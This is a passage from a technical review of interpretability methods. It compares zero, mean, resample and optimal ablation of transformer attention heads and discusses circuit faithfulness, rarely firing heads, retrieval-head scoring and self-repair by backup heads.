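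Another objection to the mean is that the head may never produce it. In the example, the head writes 3 or 1 but never 2. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that this happens with some of the individual numbers inside attention heads, which cluster around two separate values. They proposed using the most common value instead. When they replaced a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With values resampled from random or machine-generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%.

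In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed resampling as a way to test a whole hypothesis about a model. They also objected that replacing an output with its mean removes variation the model may depend on. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) accepts that replacement with the mean is the weaker test but uses it anyway, partly because the stricter test proved much harder to satisfy.

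A practical problem with resampling is that the result depends on which replacement is drawn. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement per head and uses it in both versions of the model being compared, so that chance differences between draws cannot be mistaken for an effect.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform a task without a component. The replacement for the component's output must carry no information about the current prompt, and the rest of the model must stay unchanged. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet these conditions, but Li and Janson instead choose the constant that reduces performance the least.

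They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. *Deletion* removes the information that the head's output carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or gives them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In the Mary and John example, deletion raises the loss by 0.380 nats. Zero ablation raises it by another 0.434 nats because later layers treat a zero as strong evidence for John.

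No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$, which is by definition the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resampling picks a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest. Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond that of $a^*$ to spoofing.

If everything after the head were linear and the loss were a squared distance, $a^*$ would equal the mean. Neither condition holds in a transformer, so researchers have to search for $a^*$ numerically. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation prompts has not improved for 150 steps.

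Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. They measured damage by how far the ablated model's probabilities were from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that of *counterfactual* ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with other random names. This avoids most conflicts with the rest of the prompt, but researchers have to design pairs of prompts for every task.

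| | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage per component | 0.0584 | 0.0559 | 0.0405 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's, for the median component | 11.1% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.907 |

The average damage under the three common methods differs by a factor of at most 1.4. The methods differ more in which components they rank as important, and zero ablation's ranking matches the counterfactual ranking much less closely than the others do. For the median component, the damage under all three is about three to nine times as large as under optimal ablation.

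Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a head always conveys specific information, there may be no neutral constant, and some spoofing remains. A fitted constant could also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task.

More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits, sets of components and connections that are supposed to carry out a task, make the same mistakes as the full model. Replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants improved the match for some circuits that complete Python function documentation, but large gaps remained on IOI. A constant can keep the model's average prediction close to the original without preserving its individual errors.

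### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

In 2026 an independent researcher wrote on a forum that he had nearly reported a result that depended on the replacement value. He studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into features. He looked for the feature that responded most strongly to 2,000 induction prompts compared with control prompts. He then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in that feature.

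Zero-ablating head 3 of that layer, L12H3, reduced the feature by 57%, while zero-ablating head 6, which mattered most for getting the prompts right, reduced it by only 12%. He had half-drafted an explanation in which L12H3 drives the feature. But when he replaced L12H3's output with its mean over the same prompts, the feature rose by 7%. Under mean ablation, ablating any one head in the layer changed the feature by at most about 14%.

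The result comes from a forum post and covers one layer of one model. The researcher retrained the autoencoder twice and found a similar feature each time, but the effect sizes come from a single run. He did not try resampling. The code in the post attaches its hook to the output of the whole attention layer, which Huang found unreliable, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the hook's placement first.

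Even if the numbers are correct, mean ablation doesn't show that L12H3 is irrelevant. An autoencoder computes a feature's strength from the residual stream with a nearly linear step. If a measure is exactly linear, mean ablation cannot change its average over the prompts used to compute the mean, because the head's average contribution stays the same. In the example above, Mary's logit minus John's averages 0 over all prompts before and after mean ablation, although the head determines every answer. The 7% rise would then come from the non-linear steps, or from averaging over positions where the head does something else.

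Zero ablation doesn't establish the opposite claim either. The 57% drop could come from a constant the head writes on all text or from something it does on every induction prompt, and the mean would include either one. Computing the mean on text without repetition or comparing the feature prompt by prompt would help separate these explanations.

### Testing a whole circuit

The choice of replacement has a larger effect when researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, because this test replaces hundreds of outputs at once. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains, a score usually called faithfulness.

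In 2024 the developers of AutoCircuit, a software library for such tests, re-ran three published circuits and identified six choices that vary between studies:

1. how finely to divide the model, for instance into whole heads or into their separate query, key and value inputs;
2. whether to ablate components or the connections between them;
3. which replacement value to use;
4. whether to ablate at every token or only at the positions named in the circuit;
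5. whether to damage an intact run or restore parts of a damaged one;
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated heads outside the circuit, so connections between the circuit's own heads stayed in place even if they weren't part of the circuit. When the AutoCircuit team ablated connections instead, the figure rose to nearly 150%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and about four prompts reproduced the 87%. The team suspected that a mean over very few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

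Another of the three circuits is for identifying which of three sports a named athlete plays. Accuracy was high when the team used mean ablation outside the circuit, but zero when they used resampling. When they ablated the entire model, mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, while resampling gave zero because it pushed the model towards another athlete's sport.

Newer tests on other models also find that results depend on the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used three replacement values on the same circuits. Its score for whether the circuit is *necessary* changed little (81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampling). But when it kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling.

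*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found and tested circuits by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When the replacements were mean activations instead, two circuits for the Python documentation task, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the number of connections ablated, which would also explain why necessity scores are steadier than sufficiency scores.

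The replacement value can even change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of estimating each component's importance. Several gradient-based methods did well when the replacement came from another prompt but much worse when it was zero. A circuit's faithfulness score therefore depends on the test used, and scores from different tests are not comparable.

### The case for zero ablation

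Park and colleagues defend zero ablation for a narrower purpose. They study heads that become active when further training makes a model better at reasoning, and ask how its exam scores change when a group of heads stops working completely. Zero ablation suits that question, as it suits pruning, where engineers delete heads to make a model smaller. Park and colleagues treat a large drop in scores as evidence that the model needs the heads when the test is complete removal, but don't claim that the drop accurately measures what the heads normally contribute.

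Park and colleagues also had a practical reason, which is that long mathematical solutions vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it is hard to decide which outputs to average. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuits. Both ablations cut the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that the versions of mean ablation they could build often distinguished poorly between groups of heads.

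The argument about removal is sound, but the pilot is weak evidence against using the mean. The two groups may matter about equally on that test, and a bigger contrast doesn't make a method more accurate. The results with zeros are also mixed. On AMC, zeroing the original model's heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 53.0, while zeroing the reasoning heads lowered it to 59.0. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, zeroing the reasoning heads did more harm, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 for the original model's heads. Zeroing heads from a trivia circuit reduced all four exam scores to 0 in this model, which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of reasoning.

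Zero ablation also removes the information that all the reference prompts share. In IOI, every prompt calls for a name. Replacing a head's output with its mean over these prompts preserves any signal that a name should come next, so it tests only the head's effect on the choice between names. Zero ablation also tests whether the head helps the model produce a name at all. Using a mean over ordinary web text would do much the same while keeping the head's output at a more typical level.

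Some researchers use zeros as a second check. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to less widely used languages, first replaced the heads' outputs with means from the source language, then repeated the tests with zeros. Removing the selected heads still did damage. Results varied more in tests that kept only one group of heads. In one model, a comparison group scored well when it was the only group kept, although removing it did much less damage than removing the selected heads. Such a score can reflect redundancy or the absence of other heads that interfere.

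### When the methods agree or disagree

If a head's mean output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation replace the output with almost the same thing, so agreement between them is little extra evidence. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows this for individual units, the single numbers that make up a model's activations. In five models with average activations near zero, the damage from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often well away from zero. Many of the best-known ablation results come from GPT-2 models. Before counting agreement as a second confirmation, a researcher should compare the length of the head's mean output with how much the output varies.

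If replacements that really differ cause similar damage, the result probably isn't an artefact of one of them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap within the variation between runs, while general performance fell by 1.0 point either way. In the off-by-one experiment, zeros, means and a replacement tailored to each prompt all made the model return to ordinary addition every time. Such agreement supports the claim that the model needs the removed heads for the task.

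If replacing the head's output with zeros does a lot of damage but replacing it with its mean does little, this suggests that the model depends on something constant in the output, or that the zeros themselves disrupt later layers. The mean may also do little damage because the reference prompts used to compute it share the signal of interest, which computing the mean over different text can reveal. If only resampling does a lot of damage, this shows that later layers respond to the head's output, because the wrong content disrupts them, but it doesn't show that they need that output.

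Substantial damage under optimal ablation is the strongest evidence that the model needed prompt-specific information from the head, because no other constant would have done less damage. If all four replacements do little damage, the head made little difference *on average* across the prompts tested, but it may still have determined the answer on a few of them.

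## How can a rarely firing head disappear from averages?

If a head fires on very few tokens, averaging can hide its effect whichever replacement value the researcher chooses.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a researcher scores a model by log-probability, so that the effect $\Delta$ of removing a head is the rise in the model's loss. If the head fires at a share $p$ of tokens, its mean effect is

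$$\bar{\Delta} = p\,\Delta_{\text{fire}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{fire}}$ is the average effect at tokens where the head fires, and $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the average effect at all other tokens. The table compares two invented heads.

| | Rare head | Common head |
|---|---|---|
| Firing density | 0.5% | 50% |
| Rise in loss at a firing | 0.8 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Rise in loss elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
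| Mean rise over all tokens | 0.004 nats | 0.010 nats |

If the model gives the right token a probability of 60%, removing the rare head where it fires lowers that to 27%, while removing the common head lowers it only to 59%. But the common head's mean effect is two and a half times as large, so it ranks higher by that measure.

A tiny effect at the other tokens can hide the rare head, because there are 199 of them for every firing. If the ablation lowered the loss there by 0.004 nats, this would almost cancel the increase at the firings and leave a mean of 0.00002 nats. Zero ablation can cause such shifts when a head attends to a broadcast sink. For a rare head, it is better to replace the output with its mean over ordinary text. That mean is very close to the head's dormant output, so the replacement changes little between firings and still removes about 99.5% of what a typical firing adds.

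### How many tokens does a test need?

A large enough sample would still reveal a mean of 0.004 nats. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\bar{\Delta}^2}$$

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats at firings and 0.2 elsewhere. The variance over all tokens combines the spread within each group with the gap between their means:

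$$\sigma^2 = 0.005 \times 0.8^2 + 0.995 \times 0.2^2 + 0.005 \times 0.995 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.0462$$

This gives about 22,600 tokens. If the researcher knows where the head fires and tests only those tokens, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.8, so the formula gives about 8 firings. The researcher would have to run the intact model on about 1,600 tokens to get them.

Eight observations are too few for the normal approximation. A *t*-test, which allows for small samples, needs about 10, and even that assumes no single firing accounts for most of the damage. The number of firings also varies by chance, and about one in ten samples of 1,600 tokens would contain four or fewer.

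Neighbouring tokens aren't independent either. A head that fires on one item of a numbered list will probably fire on the next. If firings come in groups of four per document, and effects within a group have a correlation of 0.5, eight firings carry about as much information as three independent ones. The estimate of 22,600 tokens is therefore too low. Researchers should sample many documents and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens.

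A small test set may not include any tokens on which the head fires. A random sample of 200 tokens would miss the rare head 37% of the time. If a head never fires in 1,000 independent tokens, its density could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Dilution in average attention

The same thing happens when a researcher ablates one component and measures the effect on another. Suppose an early head supplies the information that makes a later head fire. The researcher removes the early head and measures the later head's average attention to previous copies of the current word.

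In another invented example, the later head gives those copies a weight of 0.9 at the 0.5% of tokens where it fires and 0.02 everywhere else. Its mean weight is $0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.02 = 0.0244$. If removing the early head stops the later head from ever firing, the mean falls to 0.02, which is the same as before to two decimal places.

The mean would also fall by the same amount if the head kept firing as before and its weight at the other tokens dropped from 0.02 to 0.0156. Counting the tokens with a weight above 0.5 would distinguish the two cases, because the count would fall from 5 per 1,000 to zero if the head stopped firing and stay at 5 if only the other weights dropped.

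### Deciding when a head fires

All of this requires a measure of firing. As the two kinds of sink show, attention weight alone isn't enough. A head's weighted sum of value vectors cannot be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths:

$$\Big\| \sum_j A_{ij} v_j \Big\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\,\| v_j \|$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, uses this bound to explain why a head that attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Such a head can appear active if those tokens are ordinary words. A token that receives little attention can also contribute more than one that receives most of it. For example, if a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 to a name whose value vector has length 4, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the name contributes one of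 length 0.2.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests which of twelve scores works best by removing the heads that each one marks as inactive. The table lists six of these scores. The other six divide the same quantities by their average over the heads in the layer.

| Quantity | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | the average weight is high |
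| Entropy of the attention pattern | attention concentrates on few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | the vector is short |
| Length of all value vectors | they are short on average |
| Length of the output at the last token | the output is short |
| Length of the output at all tokens | it is short on average |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the MMLU exam. For each question, they rescored the heads and replaced the outputs of the inactive ones with zeros, so the removed heads varied between questions. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

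The share averaged 4.6% with the weight on the first token and 12.2% with the best of the other scores. The 12.2% is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever score did best for each model on the same exam. But one score, the average length of the output relative to the layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. In one version of OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, first-token weight identified 2.1% of heads, while relative output length identified 20.6%.

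The cut-off for output length also varied less between kinds of text. To mark 15% of heads as inactive in another version of OLMo-2 7B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed first-token cut-offs of 0.077, 0.109 and 0.265 on three test sets. The cut-offs for relative output length were between 0.435 and 0.473. A first-token cut-off chosen on one kind of text may therefore mark a very different share of heads on another.

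These scores aren't yet a measure of firing, though. Most of them average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a head that writes strongly at one token in 1,000 still looks inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured the output before the matrix $W_O$, which can stretch or shrink it. And they included what the head copies from sinks. A measure closer to the definition of firing would be

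$$F_i = \Big\| \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \notin \text{sinks}}} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \Big\|$$

Dividing $F_i$ by the typical output length in the layer would make the values easier to compare between layers. The researcher should also check how much halving or doubling the cut-off changes the density.

### Heads that fire only in some contexts

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* calls a head active at a token if it contributes a significant amount to the residual stream there, and dormant otherwise. The idea came from a small model with one attention head, trained on strings of characters. Most characters followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare, but after three trigger characters (*t*, *e* and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at a trigger, and at every other character to the opening marker, whose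 value vector had become very short.

In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 behaves similarly on a larger scale. It is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. If code made up 5% of a mixed test set, the average loss would rise by only about a twentieth as much as the loss on code. The increase on code is also an average over tokens, so it doesn't show whether the head acts on most of them or on a few.

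Researchers have since learned more about what keeps a head dormant. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that in OLMo-7B, the sink's attention score before the softmax was nearly the same for 128 different current tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains the sink's contribution to this constancy. The residual stream at a sink contains a few very large numbers. The normalisation step before each attention layer scales the whole vector down, leaving the other numbers close to zero, so the vector is almost the same whichever token is at the sink.

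A nearly constant sink score would work like a threshold that another token's score has to exceed. As an invented example, suppose the sink scores 6 and 98 irrelevant tokens score 0. One more token gets 4% of the attention if it scores 3, and 94% if it scores 9. This is how a head can stay dormant through long stretches of text and then fire fully on one match.

Retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text into the answer, fire just as unevenly. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them by hiding a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was the one the model generated. A head's *retrieval score* is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about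 600 tests. Its *activation frequency* is the share of tests in which it copies at least one token.

Two heads can have the same average retrieval score but fire at very different rates. For example, one head might copy 3 of the needle's 10 tokens in every test, while another copies all 10 in 30% of the tests and none in the rest. Both would have a retrieval score of 0.3, but their activation frequencies would be 100% and 30%. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that copied something in every test. Weaker retrieval heads fired only on certain tokens or in certain contexts, for instance on "in Dolores park" but not on the rest of the needle.

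Wu and colleagues also looked at tests in which the intact model invented an answer. In these tests, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the text and stayed dormant when they should have fired. This would only slightly lower a retrieval score averaged over all tests.

### How much does the set of firing heads change?

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) applied the copying test at every step of the model's answer instead of averaging over tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads passed at a typical step, but 238 passed at least once. Those 238 heads therefore fired at about 5% of the steps on average.

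Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. They compared the heads firing at each step with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores, using Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The similarity was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads, which they take as further evidence that the firing heads lie outside the list.

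The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because when 13 heads fire, their similarity to a list of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, even if all 13 are on it. A similarity of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were on the list. For the list of 20, the figure is roughly 8 or 9 of the 13. So the heads with the highest averages do most of the copying at a typical step. Averages hide the other heads, of which there are at least 138. These share the remaining half a firing per step, an average of about 0.4% of steps each.

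The ablation is more convincing. At each step, Lin and colleagues ran the intact model, noted which heads fired, discarded the token and ran the step again with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads, on average, from the top of the fixed list, probably because many heads on that list were not firing at that step. When they masked up to 20 of the firing heads, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, although some other retrieval heads began to fire in their place.

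The comparison somewhat favours the heads chosen by firing. Lin and colleagues masked many of these heads at steps where many fired, but always masked the average number from the fixed list. They also masked the firing heads as a group, so the result does not show how much one rarely firing head matters.

### Average attention can miss the cause

Average attention can be a poor guide to which heads matter for reasons other than dilution. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention with the effect of ablation in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model reads the option's score from a marker placed in front of it. When Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often chose by name rather than description, and they wanted to know which heads were responsible.

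For each of the 448 heads, they measured the average attention from the markers to the option names. They then replaced the head's output with its mean and recorded how far the model's preference for the misplaced name fell. The rank correlation between attention and effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11. The head that attended most to the names gave them 74.8% of its attention, but its rank by attention did not predict the size of its effect.

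Across groups of four consecutive layers, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from only 13 overlapping groups and a different intervention. For the groups, Khan and colleagues blocked only the attention from markers to names, which is what they had measured, whereas for single heads they removed the head's entire output at every token.

The correlation of 0.01 is probably also low because most single heads had little effect. The model's preference averaged 7.5 logits, and only 21 of the 448 heads changed it by more than one logit when ablated, so much of the ranking by effect may be noise. Many heads read the names, and the others can still do so after one is removed. Blocking the marker-to-name attention of all heads in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share of misplaced names that the model followed from 66.9% to 16.2%. This attention was therefore important to the behaviour, even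 though the amount in a single head did not predict that head's effect.

### Scoring what a head writes

Attention can also mislead because it leaves out the OV circuit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions whose answers the model has to infer from the needle. In one example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". Ranking by attention favors the head that gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing that raises the logit of "Yuki" over the head that gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3 to that logit.

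Their method, LOCOS, measures the contribution to the right answer's logit. When the model generates the answer token $y$ at position $i$, a head's contribution from an earlier position $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = u_y \cdot \left( A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \right)$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that the model reads as the logit of $y$. For a needle of $m$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the head's score at that step is

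$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}$$

The subtraction removes anything the head would write from any part of the text, such as a general preference for common words. Gema and colleagues average the score over all correct answer tokens. They leave out the thousands of tokens in the surrounding text, which would dilute the score of a head that fires only when the model answers.

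They ranked the heads on one set of prompts and tested the ranking on 800 others. They ablated a head by replacing its query, rather than its output, with the head's average query. This stops the head from choosing where to attend based on the question. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. ROUGE-L compares the wording of the model's answer with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

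| Ranking of heads | Score without the top 50 heads |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.401 |
| Copying test of Wu and colleagues, literal questions | 0.292 |
| Copying test of Wu and colleagues, inference questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle, minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The method in the "attention minus attention elsewhere" row uses the same subtraction as LOCOS but ignores what the head writes. It accounts for more than half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying test on the same questions, so much of the gain comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. Across six models, LOCOS clearly beat this attention-only method in three and did about equally well in two. LOCOS did worse in Gemma-3-27B, where removing the 20 heads it chose left the score at 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the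 20 chosen by attention alone.

Removing heads that raise the right answer's logit is bound to lower it, so the test risks being circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also removed the heads with the most negative scores, which raise that logit mainly from other parts of the text, and this hardly changed the results. Removing the top 50 heads left simple arithmetic and factual recall intact.

LOCOS counts only a head's direct contribution to the logits, so it can overlook heads that affect the logits through later heads, such as the induction head in the Mary and John sentence. LOCOS scores are also averages, so a head that supplies the answer for one rare kind of question will have a low score, just as a retrieval head that fires on one kind of needle does.

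### Choosing tokens by firing

The most direct remedy is to run the intact model first, mark the tokens where $F_i$ exceeds the cut-off, and ablate the head only at those tokens. Reporting the firing density with the average effect at firings lets a reader recover the overall mean. The researcher should also ablate the head at a random sample of other tokens, to estimate $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ and to check whether the cut-off has missed important firings.

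It is best to remove one firing at a time. If the researcher removes the head throughout a text, a rise in loss at one token may come from a firing removed 50 tokens earlier. A firing can also affect the loss at later tokens, as it does for that induction head, so the measurement should include those tokens. Even then, removing a firing can have almost no effect if later components make up for it, as the next section discusses.

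This approach finds only what the measure of firing can detect. A head whose output is moderate in length but points in exactly the right direction may fall below a length cut-off, and a researcher who looks only at marked tokens would never test it.

### Ablating everywhere and reading the largest effects

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off for when a head counts as firing by measuring its effect at every token and examining the whole distribution. Useful figures are the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the share of tokens where the effect exceeds a stated size, and the share of the total damage that falls on the top 1% of tokens. The lower end matters too, since a head can make some predictions worse.

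The choice of percentile has to account for how often the head fires. In the invented example of the rare head, the 99th percentile would fall among ordinary variation, because the head fires at only 0.5% of tokens. Assuming normal distributions, about a third of the tokens with effects above 0.5 nats would be firings, and practically all of those above 1 nat would be.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Successor Heads* on a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They had found the head from the weights of EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B model by checking which words each head's OV circuit promotes. To see what the head does in ordinary text, they measured its effect at every position in 128 random passages of 512 tokens, about 65,000 positions in all.

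They measured the head's direct effect by replacing its output in the residual stream with its mean output at the end of the model. This leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, so a researcher can save every head's output in one run and calculate all the effects from that. They then picked out two groups of positions: *winning cases*, where removing this head lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head did, and *loss-reducing cases*, where removing it raised the loss.

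Gould and colleagues read these cases and found that the head did more than count, which a single average would not have shown. It also helped to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". It sometimes copied an earlier word, and sometimes skipped ahead in a sequence, for example by promoting "third" after "first". In the cases where the head reduced the loss, counting accounted for 38.2% of the reduction, and 28.7% fitted none of these four descriptions.

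The result held up fairly well under other kinds of ablation. Counting accounted for 33% with resampling, and for 27% when Gould and colleagues included the resulting changes in later components. They also tested the link in the opposite direction by collecting 64 passages with numbered or lettered lists and checking the head at the next number or letter. It was the winning head in all 64. They call this evidence that the head is necessary for such lists, but winning shows only that its direct effect was the largest, and the model might still have produced the right number or letter without it.

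### Why the largest effects need new data

Averaging only the tokens with the largest measured effects makes a head look more important than it is. Suppose removing a head has no systematic effect, only random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The average effect over the top 0.5% of tokens will still be about 0.58 nats, similar to the rare head's 0.8 nats. A researcher who studied the rare head and kept only tokens with effects above 1 nat would report an average of about 1.6 nats, twice the true average for its firings.

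To expose the problem, the researcher has to turn the selected cases into a rule that doesn't mention the effect, such as "the head matters after an opening bracket in a lettered list", and test it on new documents. Repeating the ablation on the same tokens would only produce the same numbers. On new documents, the average effect would fall to about zero for the head with no systematic effect, but stay near 0.8 nats for the rare head if the rule picks out its firings.

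Choosing tokens by how strongly the head fires in the intact model avoids this bias, but only if the researcher fixes the cut-off before looking at the effects. Trying ten cut-offs and reporting the one that shows the most damage reintroduces the bias, as does searching hundreds of heads for the one with the most extreme tail.

Khan and colleagues applied the same principle to choosing heads. They ranked Laya's heads using questions about company departments and topics, then tested the ranking on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. On the new questions, the intact model followed the misplaced name 75.0% of the time. This fell to 66.9% without the top ten heads and 73.6% without ten random ones. Removing the top 40 lowered it to 40.6%, compared with 70.0% for 40 random heads. But removing the top 40 also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 74.7%, so it impaired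 more than the reading of names.

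## Why can removing a head that fired change almost nothing?

Removing a head can have almost no effect even on the tokens where it fired and wrote something useful, because other parts of the model supply the same information or compensate when it goes missing. This differs from dilution, in which averaging hides a few large effects.

### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose two heads each write 1 when they fire, and a later layer turns their sum into a logit difference but stops responding above 1:

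$$\text{logit difference} = 3 \times \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1)$$

With both heads in place, the logit difference is 3. It stays at 3 if the researcher removes only one head, but drops to 0 if they remove both. Testing the heads one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, although the model needs at least one of them to do the task.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If a cause is something the effect would not have happened without, then neither rock caused the bottle to break. Ablation applies the same definition to a model, so it can miss causes in the same way.

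Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which Suzy's rock hits first and leaves nothing for Billy's to break. In a model, preemption means that the second head has no effect as long as the first one works. Preemption is easier to investigate, because a researcher who knows the first head can remove it and see which head takes over. Overdetermination offers no obvious place to start. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components usually add to each other's effects, so removing one tends to cause a small but measurable loss.

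Removing every pair of heads in turn would reveal cases where either of two heads is enough. GPT-2 small has $144 \times 143 / 2 = 10{,}296$ pairs, which would take about four hours to test at the speed of Huang's single-head sweep. But if any one of three heads is enough, the third still works after the other two are removed, and there are 487,344 sets of three to test. Llama-3-8B, with 1,024 heads, has 523,776 pairs alone.

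Mueller recommends inserting outputs as well as removing them. In the example, the researcher would take a prompt where neither head fires and insert one head's output from a prompt where that head fires. Inserting either head's output raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, so this test finds both heads.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the right answer's logit, with every later component held as it was. Ordinary ablation measures the *total effect*, which includes everything later components do differently once the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

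$$\text{self-repair} = (\text{logit}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{intact}}) - (\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}})$$

Here DE is the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and its replacement adds nothing, the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Negative self-repair for a head with a positive direct effect means the ablation made later components work worse.

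### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The first well-known case came from the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that wrote directly to the logits and found eight *backup name movers* that had taken over. Four of these closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mostly copy the name that appears twice.

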